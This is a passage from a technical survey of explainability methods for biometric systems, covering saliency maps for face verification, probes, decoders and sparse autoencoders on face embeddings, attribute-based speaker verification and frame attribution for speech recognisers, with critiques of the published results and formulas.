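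Huber and colleagues' method, xSSAB, sorts the entries into those with a_n of at least t/N and those below it. It adds up the products in each group and takes the gradient of each sum with respect to the pixels:

s₊ = Σ a_n over the first group, s₋ = Σ a_n over the second

map = |∂s₊/∂x| − |∂s₋/∂x|

The bars mean that only the size of the gradient counts. xSSAB averages this size over the three colour channels and blurs the result. It took about a quarter of a second to produce a map on the test machine, compared with 12 seconds for xFace, but xFace was better at finding foreign patches planted in the photographs.

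Lu and colleagues think a single gradient for a whole group is too noisy, because the gradient can fluctuate sharply and even vanish for an entry that matters. FGGB, their method from 2024, therefore makes a separate map for every entry F_n of the embedding, scales each map to the same overall size, and only then adds them up:

map = Σ_n ( |∂F_n/∂x| / ‖∂F_n/∂x‖ ) · (a_n − t/N)

Positive values in the sum form the similar map and negative values the dissimilar one.

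A toy embedding with four entries shows the difference. Its products are 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and −0.02, which add up to a score of 0.41. The threshold is 0.36, so each entry's share is 0.09. xSSAB puts both the third and fourth entries in the group that counts against the match, and does not record that the third missed its share by only 0.01. FGGB gives the four maps the weights 0.11, 0.06, −0.01 and −0.11, so the third hardly counts. The drawback of the scaling is that an entry that barely responds to the photograph gets a map as strong as one that responds a great deal.

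FAME takes many small steps instead of one gradient. It grew out of a 2017 technique for fooling face recognition systems with slightly altered photographs. To find the pixels that support a match, it repeats

x̄ ← x̄ − (1/255) · ∇s / max|∇s|

starting from the original photograph x. The gradient ∇s says how each pixel affects the score at that moment, and dividing by its largest value means that the most sensitive pixel changes by one brightness level per step. After 500 steps the map is the total change |x̄ − x|, converted to grey and blurred.

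The method recomputes the gradient at every step because a single gradient is accurate only for tiny changes. In Zhang and Günther's trials, a map from one step was too coarse to be useful. The maps stabilized after between 75 and 200 steps, and beyond 300 the extra steps mostly added background, which suggests that their default of 500 is too high. The width of a highlighted region also depends partly on the blur setting. Light blur produces noisy highlights around the nose and mouth, while heavy blur highlights almost the whole face.

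A more basic worry about FAME is that techniques for fooling a network work because the network reacts to changes that no real face would show. The pixels that are easiest to exploit may therefore not be the ones that drove the original match. Tests are needed to show whether the two sets of pixels mostly overlap.

### Sunglasses, profiles and distant cameras

Zhang and Günther ran five methods on three collections of photographs that each isolate one difficulty. AR Face has people in sunglasses or scarves, CFP pairs frontal photographs with profiles, and SCface comes from indoor surveillance cameras at several distances. These are the results for their deepest network, with deletion first (lower is better) and insertion second (higher is better):

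| Method | Sunglasses | Scarf | Frontal and profile | Medium distance | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 / 77.9 | 69.5 / 80.5 | 74.9 / 85.2 | 67.6 / 69.9 | 54.5 / 54.4 |
| Grad-CAM without averaging | 60.4 / 90.1 | 59.1 / 90.8 | 59.3 / 94.4 | 59.1 / 80.6 | 52.4 / 59.5 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4 / 91.2 | 55.5 / 93.4 | 56.3 / 96.1 | 57.4 / 80.4 | 51.4 / 58.8 |
| FGGB | 58.1 / 83.7 | 58.2 / 86.6 | 58.7 / 90.9 | 58.5 / 75.6 | 52.2 / 57.9 |
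| FAME | 56.1 / 92.1 | 55.1 / 93.4 | 55.8 / 96.2 | 57.2 / 82.0 | 52.7 / 60.2 |

FAME ranks first or ties for first in nearly every comparison, but its lead over CorrRISE is small, and on profiles it is half a point or less. CorrRISE has the better deletion score at the far distance. CorrRISE ran with 500 masks here instead of its later default of 1,000, which probably lowered its scores only slightly, since doubling the number of masks made little difference in Lu and colleagues' own test.

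Plain Grad-CAM is clearly the worst. It has two faults, the averaging and the stretched grid. The version in the second row of the table drops the averaging but keeps the grid, and it closes most of the gap with the better methods. With sunglasses, the insertion score rises from 77.9 to 90.1, only two points below FAME. In these tests, then, the averaging causes most of the loss, and the displaced cells matter less than the pictures of them suggest. However, a shift of a centimetre or two on a face could still mislead a person reading the map while barely changing the score.

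Oddly, all five methods got a deletion score of 50.6 on AR Face's plain photographs, which have neither sunglasses nor scarves, so the score didn't separate them on what should be the easiest case. On pairs of frontal photographs from CFP, CorrRISE had the best insertion score (96.8) but a deletion score as bad as plain Grad-CAM's (86.5 against 86.4). A single ranking of the methods hides both the tie and the disagreement between CorrRISE's two scores.

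It also matters who ran the comparison. FAME won the one by its own developers, who had to rebuild FGGB from its published description. Lu and colleagues gave FGGB the better deletion score on Labeled Faces in the Wild when they introduced it, 24.2 against 24.5 for CorrRISE. In the longer paper on CorrRISE, Lu and colleagues report 25.7 for FGGB and 23.4 for CorrRISE. If the same group, using the same kind of network and the same photographs, can reverse the order, then gaps of a point or so shouldn't decide which method to use. (Their scores come from matching pairs only, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table.)

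The 2026 comparison leaves out xSSAB and xFace. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* tests both, tracking the similarity score rather than accuracy. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, xFace had an insertion score of 0.787 and xSSAB 0.660, while a map of random pixels got 0.658. On frontal and profile pairs, xSSAB's insertion score was slightly worse than random. Its deletion scores, where lower is better, were much better than random, at 0.481 against 0.658 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Removing the pixels xSSAB ranks highest therefore lowers the similarity score much more than removing random pixels does, but showing only those pixels restores it about as little as showing random ones.

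That pattern is plausible for a scatter of isolated points. Lu and colleagues had already noticed such scatter in gradient maps, and they blur every map before testing to compensate. In their tests, xSSAB trails by only a few points. xFace, CorrRISE and FAME are probably better for a user who wants to see a coherent region.

Gradient-based methods are no longer always faster than mask-based ones. For 700 pairs processed one at a time, Zhang and Günther measured 6 minutes for Grad-CAM, 35 for FAME, 124 for CorrRISE and 159 for FGGB, which needs a backward pass for every entry of the embedding. Processing in batches would shorten these times. CorrRISE remains the sensible choice for a system that returns scores but not gradients. With full access, FAME is somewhat better than CorrRISE on most of these tests and more than three times as fast.

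### Do two strangers have "dissimilar regions"?

The dissimilar maps that most of these methods produce have a clear meaning when a photograph contains a known obstruction or edit, because the correct answer is then known. When one photograph of a person has a scarf over the mouth, FAME's dissimilar map marks the mouth, and removing the scarf would raise the score. Knoche and Rigoll copied the eyes, or half the face, from one person's photograph into another's. Their map marked the copied part as similar and the rest as dissimilar, though less clearly when they copied one eye and the mouth.

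The embeddings of two different people tend to lie nearly at right angles, so their similarity score is close to zero without any particular feature lowering it. The system rejects the pair because too little matches. This is consistent with Zhang and Günther's doubts about dissimilar maps, which they leave out of their measurements.

Some test results support dissimilar maps. On non-matching pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, Lu and colleagues report deletion scores (lower is better) of 45.0 and 48.1 for the gradient methods FGGB and xSSAB, against 75.6 and 79.6 for the masking methods xFace and CorrRISE. Removing the pixels that the gradient methods mark turns rejections into false matches. Masking does badly because the similarity score of two strangers is already so low that covering part of a face hardly changes it.

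To fix this, Lu and colleagues gave CorrRISE a second score for each mask. They build a composite that keeps the first face wherever the mask has its squares and fills in everything else from the second face, and compare it with the second face. The score that enters the correlation becomes

s_k = s(masked A, B) + λ · s(composite, B), with λ = (s − 1)/(s + 1)

where s is the score of the untouched pair. For strangers with a score near 0, λ is close to −1 and the composite counts fully. For a near-perfect match, λ is close to 0 and it drops out. If the squares happen to sit on a part of A that is very unlike B, the composite matches B poorly, and the correlation marks that part as dissimilar. The deletion score improved from 79.6 to 63.7, and the insertion score rose to 93.6, slightly above all the rivals.

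I would not take these results as proof that the regions mean what their name suggests, and the reason lies in the formulas.

FGGB's weights, a_n − t/N, add up to s − t, which is positive for every match and negative for every rejection. If the maps for the 512 entries looked alike, their sum would be that common map multiplied by s − t. Every rejection would then get a "dissimilar" map of whatever the network is generally sensitive to in that face, no matter who the other person was. Real maps differ from entry to entry, but the more alike they are, the less the highlighted regions depend on the other face.

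FAME has a similar problem. It lowers s for one map and raises s for the other, and the two gradients are exact opposites. After the first step, the same pixels have changed by the same amounts in opposite directions. Because the map ignores direction, the similar and dissimilar maps are identical at that point and can differ only after later steps. Zhang and Günther remark that on frontal and profile pairs both maps concentrated on the bridge of the nose and the contour of the cheek, as one would expect if the maps mostly show sensitivity.

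The deletion test has a weakness too. It blacks out pixels throughout the test set, apparently in both photographs of a pair, so two strangers may match only because both photographs have large black areas.

So a dissimilar map is useful when the system has rejected someone who should have matched, since a scarf or a turned head may explain the rejection. For two strangers, a better test is to find which part of one face would raise the score most if it were replaced by the same part of the other. This test gives an answer for any pair, and Lu and colleagues' composites come close to it.

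### A score that comes apart into patches

All of the methods so far try to divide up a score that the network computed as a whole. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* proposes a network, RRFNet, whose score divides by design. It cuts each photograph into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, embeds every patch separately, and averages the results. With f_i for the patch embeddings of one face and g_j for those of the other, the similarity score is

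s = Σ_i Σ_j (f_i · g_j) / ( ‖Σ_i f_i‖ ‖Σ_j g_j‖ )

That is a sum of 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms, one for each pair of patches, with one patch from each photograph. The terms give a patch's contribution directly, without estimation, and a negative term means that the pair lowered the score.

The restriction barely reduces accuracy. RRFNet averaged 95.1% over the seven test sets, the same as an ArcFace network trained on the same photographs, and a version with five larger patches reached 95.5%. Training took 81 hours instead of 17. RRFNet's maps had better insertion and deletion scores than xFace's maps of ArcFace, although the two sets of maps came from different networks as well as different methods.

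The terms show how much a single heat map leaves out. In matching pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, only 46% of patches found their closest partner at the same position in the other photograph, falling to 20% for pairs of frontal and profile photographs. In this network, blurring the least similar parts of matching pairs, often the hair, raised some scores but left the overall rate of false non-matches unchanged.

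The processing within each patch is still opaque, because a deep network turns those 28 by 28 pixels into 512 numbers. RRFNet can also explain only its own scores, so it can't show why an existing passport gate turned a traveller away.

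## Finding out what a face or voice embedding encodes

A saliency map can show that a match depended on the area around the eyes, but not whether the network responded to the shape of the eyes, a pair of glasses or the wrinkles beside them. To find out, researchers study the embedding, because the similarity score is computed only from its 512 numbers. Speaker verification systems, which check whether two recordings come from the same person, compare voice embeddings in much the same way.

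Researchers can train a classifier to predict an attribute from an embedding, use another network to reconstruct the original face from it, or split the embedding into a larger set of features that are easier to name.

### Predicting attributes from the embedding

A linear probe for glasses computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

where x is the embedding, p is the estimated probability that the person wears glasses, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled photographs. The weights form an arrow in the same space as the embedding, and the probe measures how far the embedding points along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. A more powerful classifier might piece the answer together from scattered hints, so its success would say less about how the embedding is organised.

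*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann et al., 2020) describes earlier studies in which linear classifiers predicted personality traits such as "impulsive" and "warm" from face embeddings. Human raters had assigned those traits, so the embeddings held information about the impression a face makes, which may be unrelated to the person's character.

Terhörst and colleagues tried to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They called 39 attributes easily predictable because the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the attribute) exceeded 90%. Another 35 passed 90% only on the half of the photographs where the classifier was most confident. The easiest attributes included age, hairstyle, beards, make-up and glasses, many of which a face recogniser should ignore because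 they change from one photograph to the next.

The total of 74 is somewhat high because the 113 attributes come from two photo collections whose lists overlap (both include baldness), and for one collection the researchers discarded about half of the labels as unclear, which removed many hard cases. A failed prediction also doesn't show that the information is missing. Terhörst and colleagues point out that the pattern may be too complex for the classifier, or there may be too few training examples.

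Voice embeddings also hold more than identity. In *Explainable Attribute-Based Speaker Verification*, Wu, Luu and colleagues (2024) trained small neural classifiers on embeddings from ECAPA, a widely used speaker verification network. The classifiers got gender right 99% of the time, age group 73%, nationality 70% and profession 65%. Guessing each label in proportion to how common it is would be right 50%, 17%, 32% and 13% of the time. The speakers in the profession test were celebrities, many recorded at work, so the classifier may have relied partly on the recording setting, such as the echo of a large hall where a politician was speaking.

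### Drawing the face back

Probes can find only the attributes that someone thought to label. To look for others, researchers can use a decoder, a network trained to turn embeddings back into photographs. Some decoders are trained to reproduce the original photograph directly. Others, such as Arc2Face, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the embedding. Modern decoders produce realistic portraits that closely resemble the original person, so a stolen gallery of embeddings is nearly as sensitive as a stolen gallery of photographs.

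A decoder always generates a complete face, so the image can include details that the embedding doesn't encode. If the embedding contains nothing about the ears, the decoder generates ears like those in its training photographs, and they look as convincing as the rest of the face. A diffusion model can generate several images from the same embedding by starting from different noise. Details that change between these images probably came from the decoder.

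*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues that reconstructed faces and then measured how strongly the embeddings encoded each attribute. The embeddings encoded shape, such as the jawline and the proportions of the face, more strongly than expression and head pose. This is compatible with Terhörst and colleagues' finding that changeable attributes are easy to predict, because a classifier can predict an attribute well even when the embedding encodes it only weakly.

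### Splitting an embedding into features

A face has far more than 512 nameable traits, so the network has to mix several into each entry of the embedding. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form:

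f(x) = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, turns the embedding x into a much longer list f(x) with one activation per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line multiplies each activation by that feature's dictionary vector, a column of W_dec, and adds them up to get x̂, a reconstruction of the embedding. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

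L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations.

Ideally, a bearded man in a cap would then come out as something like 0.5 × "beard" + 0.4 × "cap" plus a few other features. Training doesn't supply the names, though, and nothing guarantees that a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise. (Researchers apply probes and sparse autoencoders to Whisper's internal activations too.)

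### SCOUT: from a typed description to an edited embedding

In *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026), a user describes a trait in words, and the software automatically looks for a matching feature and uses it to edit embeddings.

The software first trains a dictionary of 8,192 features on about 17 million embeddings of photographs from Glint360K, a public collection. Each embedding activates 32 features on average. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

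It then ranks the features with the help of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text. For baldness, CLIP scores each photograph against three descriptions of the trait, such as "hairless head", and three of its absence, such as "thick hair". The 1,024 photographs with the highest scores form a positive set and the 1,024 with the lowest a negative set. Each feature n gets the score

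S_n = r_n⁺ − r_n⁻

where r_n⁺ and r_n⁻ are the fractions of the positive and negative sets that activate it. A feature active on 900 of the bald photographs and 100 of the others would score 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78. The ten best features then face a check in the opposite direction. The software collects the 10,000 photographs that activate a feature most strongly, counting each person once, and drops the feature unless CLIP classifies at least 80% of them as bald. Otherwise a feature for old men might pass, since it would be active on many bald people and few with thick hair.

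In the third stage, a decoder draws faces from embeddings so that people can see what a feature does. The fourth moves an embedding x along the chosen feature:

x′(α) = (x + α d) / ‖x + α d‖

Here d is the feature's dictionary vector scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. The software generates an image from the edited embedding x′ and uses CLIP to score it for baldness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attribute gain is the increase in this score over the score for an image generated from the unedited embedding x. The software also records the cosine similarity between x′ and x.

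Todorov and colleagues ran SCOUT on four face recognition networks, two convolutional and two transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part. With α = 0.4, the gain for baldness, averaged over 100 faces, ranged from 0.28 to 0.53 across the networks. The table shows how well each dictionary reconstructed the embeddings. It also shows how often the system failed to match two photographs of the same person before and after a much stronger edit (α = 1) to one of them.

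| Network | Cosine of embedding and reconstruction | Missed matches, no edit | Missed matches, average feature | Missed matches, worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.77 | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.81 | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| ArcFace, convolutional | 0.77 | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| Swin, transformer | 0.83 | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |

A cosine of 0.77 means that the dictionary doesn't capture about 40% of the embedding's squared length (1 − 0.77² = 0.41). The reported mean squared error of 0.0008 is small only because it is averaged over 512 entries. The edits keep the uncaptured part because they start from the original embedding, but the dictionary still misses much of what the networks encode.

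### How far to trust the drawings

Baldness isn't directly visible in an embedding, so to check whether an edit made the face balder, people rely on an image generated from the edited embedding and on CLIP's score for that image. Either could be misleading.

Todorov and colleagues checked the images by decoding the same edits with both Arc2Face and a simpler decoder that they had used for all four networks. For four further traits, the gains rose with both decoders, though by different amounts, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one decoder. But they could make this comparison only for the ArcFace network, and two decoders can share a bias. If most bald people in both sets of training photographs are older men, both decoders may produce a bald face from an edit that only makes the face older and more masculine.

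The CLIP experiment used separate descriptions to find a feature and to judge it, and varied the wording of the judging set in 100 ways, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But the same CLIP model was used for both steps, so if it scores a high forehead as baldness, that error will affect both. Human raters or an independently trained classifier would be a better check. It would also help to move embeddings equally far along unrelated features and measure how much CLIP's baldness score rises.

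The high cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because adding a vector of length 0.4 to one of length 1 can't turn it by more than 24 degrees. The cosine therefore stays above 0.91 whichever feature is used. SCOUT was also compared with StyleCLIP, which edits photographs instead of embeddings. At their largest gains for baldness, SCOUT kept a similarity of 0.91 and StyleCLIP 0.49, but only StyleCLIP's edited photograph went back through the face recognition network before the similarity was measured. Running SCOUT's drawing through the network would show whether it still matches the original person.

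The missed matches in the table are a more direct test of identity, but they are counted at a lenient threshold that allows one false match per hundred comparisons, while NIST's default allows one per million. At α = 1, a feature unrelated to either face multiplies their similarity score by about 0.7. A match at 0.41 would fall to 0.29, below the earlier example threshold of 0.35. Todorov and colleagues conclude that matching remains "essentially unchanged", but this may not hold at a stricter threshold, such as at a passport gate.

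### FaceMINT: naming features by hand

SCOUT builds on work by some of the same researchers. *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) first applied the technique to face embeddings, and Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, turned it into a software library with much larger dictionaries of 65,536 features. These reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly, with the TopK versions reaching cosines of 0.9998 and above, but the TopK versions use 400 active features per embedding for an AdaFace network and 200 for a Swin one. A list of 400 features is hardly simpler than the 512 numbers in the original embedding, and is too long for a person to read as an explanation. SCOUT uses only 32 active features, which are easier to read but capture less of the embedding.

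To name each feature, Rot and colleagues had two examiners look at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and a name was kept only if both agreed on it. They sampled 200 features from each dictionary, all active on between one photograph in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Very rare features often had too few photographs to interpret or were specific to a single person, and nearly all the very common ones they examined showed no recognisable pattern. The 16 published examples include infants, baseball caps, caricatures and bindis (forehead marks worn mainly in South Asia).

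They then asked 89 people to describe what the photographs for 11 of these features had in common. About 98% recognised the infants and 89% the bindis, but only 25% saw squinting, 19% red cheeks and 17% a large forehead. Agreement between two examiners who know what to look for is evidently a weak test for subtle traits.

A feature can also look more general than it is. The 256 photographs that activated the bindi feature most strongly showed 41 people, and one person appeared in 92 of them, so the feature may partly respond to a few individuals. SCOUT avoids this problem by counting each person once.

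### When a readable attribute doesn't affect the match

An attribute can be easy to read from an embedding and still make almost no difference to a match. Suppose a probe for glasses has a direction w of length 1. The similarity score of two embeddings a and b, both also of length 1, splits into

a · b = (a · w)(b · w) + the contribution of all other directions

If people with glasses have a value of 0.05 along the glasses direction w, people without have −0.05, and hardly anyone falls in between, the probe is almost always right. But this direction adds only 0.0025 to the score when both people wear glasses or neither does, and subtracts 0.0025 when only one does. That is too little to overturn a match with a score of 0.41 when the threshold is 0.35.

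Instead of training a probe, Leroy and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of different people's photographs lie closer together when the photographs share an attribute. In five face recognition networks, sharing an attribute measurably affected the distance for a large majority of 40 attributes. The effect tended to be larger for attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs, as it should be in a good recogniser. But the effect is still a correlation. Long hair, for example, may appear to matter because most people with long hair in the collection are women, and the embeddings of men and women lie well apart.

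An intervention separates the two by changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone. Rot and colleagues edited photographs in this way and compared each with its original:

| Edit | Feature's activation before and after | Cosine of original and edited photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Remove beard | 1.67 → 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Remove baseball cap | 1.52 → 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Remove eyeglasses | 0.17 → 0.002 | 0.88 |
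| Remove bindi | 1.73 → 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Add hair to a bald man | 0.47 → 0.02 | 0.75 |

The features responded as their names predict. Rot and colleagues point out that the cosines stay well above the networks' match thresholds of 0.25 and 0.2, so the person remains recognisable. However, removing a bindi lowered the cosine from 1, the score for an unedited copy, to 0.58, which is a large drop. Leroy and colleagues found that two ordinary photographs of the same person average only about 0.6 in a smaller AdaFace network, so the edit moved the embedding roughly as far as switching to another photograph. Some of that shift may come from traces left by the editing, which could be checked by making an equally large edit to a cheek.

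Rot and colleagues argue that the edits switched off only the named feature, because the number of active features barely changed. But that number can't show this, since some features may have replaced others. The beard feature's activation was 1.67, while the whole embedding had a length of about 22. If dictionary vectors have length 1, as is common, switching off that feature alone would leave the cosine above 0.99, but it was 0.73, so many other activations must have changed too.

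Isolating a feature's effect requires changing that feature inside the embedding. Stevens and colleagues encode the activations with a dictionary, record the reconstruction error, change one feature, decode, and add the error back. Any change in the model's output then comes from that feature's dictionary vector. For a face recogniser, the relevant output is the similarity score.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition with the same requirement, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if changing it changes the concept's role in the prediction. SCOUT's ranking addresses the first condition. Its drawings do not quite address the second, because they show that an edit changes a decoder's output, while a face recogniser predicts matches. Counting how many matches and rejections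 change when the baldness feature is set to zero would settle whether that feature meets the second condition. Ronge and colleagues also found that the effect of changing a feature in a language model depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, which is a reason to run such tests on many examples.

### A second training run gives a different dictionary

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a similar dictionary vector (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in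 about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable features mattered less. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. But they weren't pure noise, because as a group they covered much the same directions in every run. The runs seem to have divided roughly the same space into different individual features.

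Even when two sparse autoencoders have identical dictionaries, their encoders can activate different features for the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* and also measured how much the active features differed between two runs on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. After they paired up the features of the two runs, the dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, but only 52% of the features that either run activated on an input were active in both.

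They added three remedies one at a time: allowing negative activations, penalising dictionary vectors that overlap when they are active together, and using an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. With all three, the overlap on one kind of artificial data rose from 11% to 99.7%. On DINOv2, the first two raised it from 52% to 59%, but adding the third lowered it to 36%. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that kept reappearing, which reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Other groups tie dictionary vectors to typical examples in the data, or force the features into a fixed order of importance.

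None of these measurements used face embeddings, so the 75% figure may not apply to them. Training ten SCOUT dictionaries to check this would take less than four hours. A baldness feature that appeared in only one of the ten could still be a useful editing tool, but it would be weak evidence that the face recogniser itself represents baldness as a single feature.

### Building the score from named attributes

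Wu and colleagues avoid the search for hidden features by making a speaker verification system decide from attributes that already have names. Classifiers estimate the gender, nationality, age group and profession of the speaker in each recording, giving a probability for every possible value. The system then computes one cosine per attribute between the two recordings' lists of probabilities. A second, small model turns the resulting four numbers into a score. (Wu (2025), in *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, also mentions accent, but the system doesn't use it.)

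They tested it on 37,720 pairs of recordings from 40 celebrities. The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common:

| System | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Four predicted attributes | 18% |
| Four attributes, correct labels | 15% |
| X-vector embedding (opaque) | 3.5% |
| ECAPA embedding (opaque) | 1.8% |

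The readable system makes ten times as many errors as ECAPA. Better classifiers would help only a little, because the error rate is still 15% when all the labels are correct. A system that has only nationality, gender, profession and age can't distinguish two American actresses of the same age. Profession was the most useful single attribute, with an error rate of 26% when used alone, but Wu doubts that this would hold for people who aren't celebrities.

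The system is also less transparent than its four named inputs suggest. With gender alone, the error rate was 34% using predicted probabilities and 36% using correct labels. Predictions can give a lower error rate than correct labels only if they carry other information about the voice. The same may happen with nationality. If the classifier splits its probability between Irish and Dutch in the same way for two recordings, that match suggests the same speaker, whatever the speaker's nationality. Making each classifier output a single value instead of probabilities removes this extra information and raises the best system's error rate from 18% to 23%. Even then, each classifier is a neural network, and how it reaches its output remains hidden.

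Wu raises the further objection that several of these attributes are legally or socially sensitive. A system built this way must judge people by them. The classifiers' success on ECAPA embeddings suggests that an opaque embedding could use them too.

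## Finding which audio a transcript rests on

A speech recogniser builds its transcript token by token, and each token may depend on a different stretch of sound, whereas a voice embedding summarises a whole recording in one list of numbers. If a recogniser transcribes "kitchen" as "chicken", a developer will want to know whether the error came from the sound of the word itself, a nearby noise, or no specific part of the recording. Some methods silence parts of the recording and compare the transcripts. Others can explain a single token, but they need token probabilities or attention weights.

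### Silencing frames at random

Wu and colleagues' X-ASR framework includes three transcript-only methods. It divides a recording into frames of 512 audio samples (32 milliseconds) and makes 100 variants, each with 5% of the frames silenced. A variant counts as "correct" if its transcript passes the chosen test, either the strict rule (no changed words) or the loose one (similar sentence embeddings).

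Statistical fault localisation comes from software testing, where engineers track down a faulty line of code by checking which lines ran in the tests that failed. In Wu's account of the audio version, the score of a frame is based on

score of frame j = f_j / (f_j + p_j)

Here f_j is the number of variants in which frame j is silent and the transcript changes, and p_j is the number in which frame j is silent and the transcript stays correct. If a frame is silent in five variants and the transcript changes in four of them, the frame scores 0.8.

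LIME, a method from 2016 that people use on all kinds of models, replaces the recogniser with a simple formula that imitates it for this one recording:

g(z) = β₀ + Σ_j β_j z_j

z_j is 1 if frame j is audible and 0 if it is silent. LIME chooses the constants β to minimise

Σ_z w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with w(z) = exp(−d(z)² / σ²)

where f(z) is 1 for a correct variant and 0 for an incorrect one, d(z) is the number of silent frames, and σ controls how much less a heavily silenced variant counts. A large β_j means that keeping frame j audible helps to preserve the transcript.

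One hundred variants is a small number for a five-second recording. The recording has about 156 frames, so each variant silences about eight of them, and each frame is silent in only about five variants. A fault localisation score is therefore based on about five trials, and in each trial the seven other silent frames could have caused the change. LIME has to estimate 156 weights from 100 results, which has no unique solution unless the software adds a further constraint. LIME's weighting of the variants also has no effect if every variant silences the same number of frames, because they all get the same weight.

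Whichever method ranks the frames, X-ASR then starts from silence and adds frames from the top of the ranking until the transcript counts as correct. The added frames are the explanation.

### Ranking segments by responsibility

The third method in X-ASR adapts work on images from *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021). The ordinary test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the outcome changes. This test fails if, for example, either of two sounds is enough to identify a word, because removing only one changes nothing and so neither looks like a cause.

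Their definition allows for backups. Applied to audio, a segment S is a cause of the transcript if there is a set of other segments, called a witness, that meets three conditions:

- The witness does not contain S.
- Silencing the witness, or any part of it, leaves the transcript unchanged.
- Silencing the witness and S together changes the transcript.

The responsibility of S is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of segments in its smallest witness. A segment that changes the transcript on its own has an empty witness, so k = 0 and its responsibility is 1. A segment with no witness has responsibility 0.

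Suppose a recording of "kitchen" has four segments, "ki", "tch", "en" and a pause, and the recogniser outputs "kitchen" whenever "ki" and at least one of "tch" and "en" are audible. Silencing "ki" alone changes the output, so its responsibility is 1. Silencing "tch" changes the output only if "en" is already silent, so "en" is its witness and its responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for "en", with "tch" as its witness. Silencing the pause never changes the output, so its responsibility is 0.

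Published versions of the definition do not all give these values:

| Segment | All three conditions | Printed pseudocode | Formula in Wu's thesis | "Sufficient responsibility" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ki" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "tch" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "en" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pause | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues state all three conditions in words, but their pseudocode omits the last one. It searches for the smallest set of other segments that can be silenced without changing the transcript, but doesn't check whether also silencing S would change it. The smallest such set is always the empty set, so every segment gets a score of 1. The pseudocode for images omits the same condition.

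The formula in Wu's thesis restores that condition but omits the one before it. Silencing the pause together with "ki" changes the transcript, so the formula gives the pause 1/2, although "ki" alone caused the change. These errors may be in the write-up and not in the software, but it is still safer to reimplement the method from the three conditions.

The last column shows a newer measure from Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of segments that contains S and is just enough to produce the output with everything else masked. The pause correctly gets 0, but "ki" ties with the two sounds that can stand in for each other, so the measure no longer shows that "ki" is indispensable.

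Computing exact responsibilities for 156 frames would mean trying up to 2¹⁵⁶ combinations. The method approximates them instead:

1. Cut the recording at three random points into four regions.
2. Silence every combination of regions and label each resulting transcript.
3. Compute the responsibility of each region.
4. Cut the regions that have some responsibility into smaller ones and repeat.
5. Start again from new random cuts, average the results, and rank the frames.

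The random cuts affect the result. In one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, a single round of cuts gave a crude map, and the map was still getting sharper after dozens more. X-ASR used three rounds. The bus also had more than one explanation, since the area around the rear tyre was enough by itself and so was a separate part of the picture. A recording can presumably have several sufficient sets of frames too, but X-ASR returns just one.

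### Explanations that keep nearly everything

Wu repeated the X-ASR experiments in 2025 on 1,000 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection, and 1,000 from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences. The three recognisers were Google's commercial service and two open systems, Sphinx and DeepSpeech. To measure agreement, he took the explanation for Google's transcript and computed the fraction of frames that stayed the same in the explanation for another recogniser:

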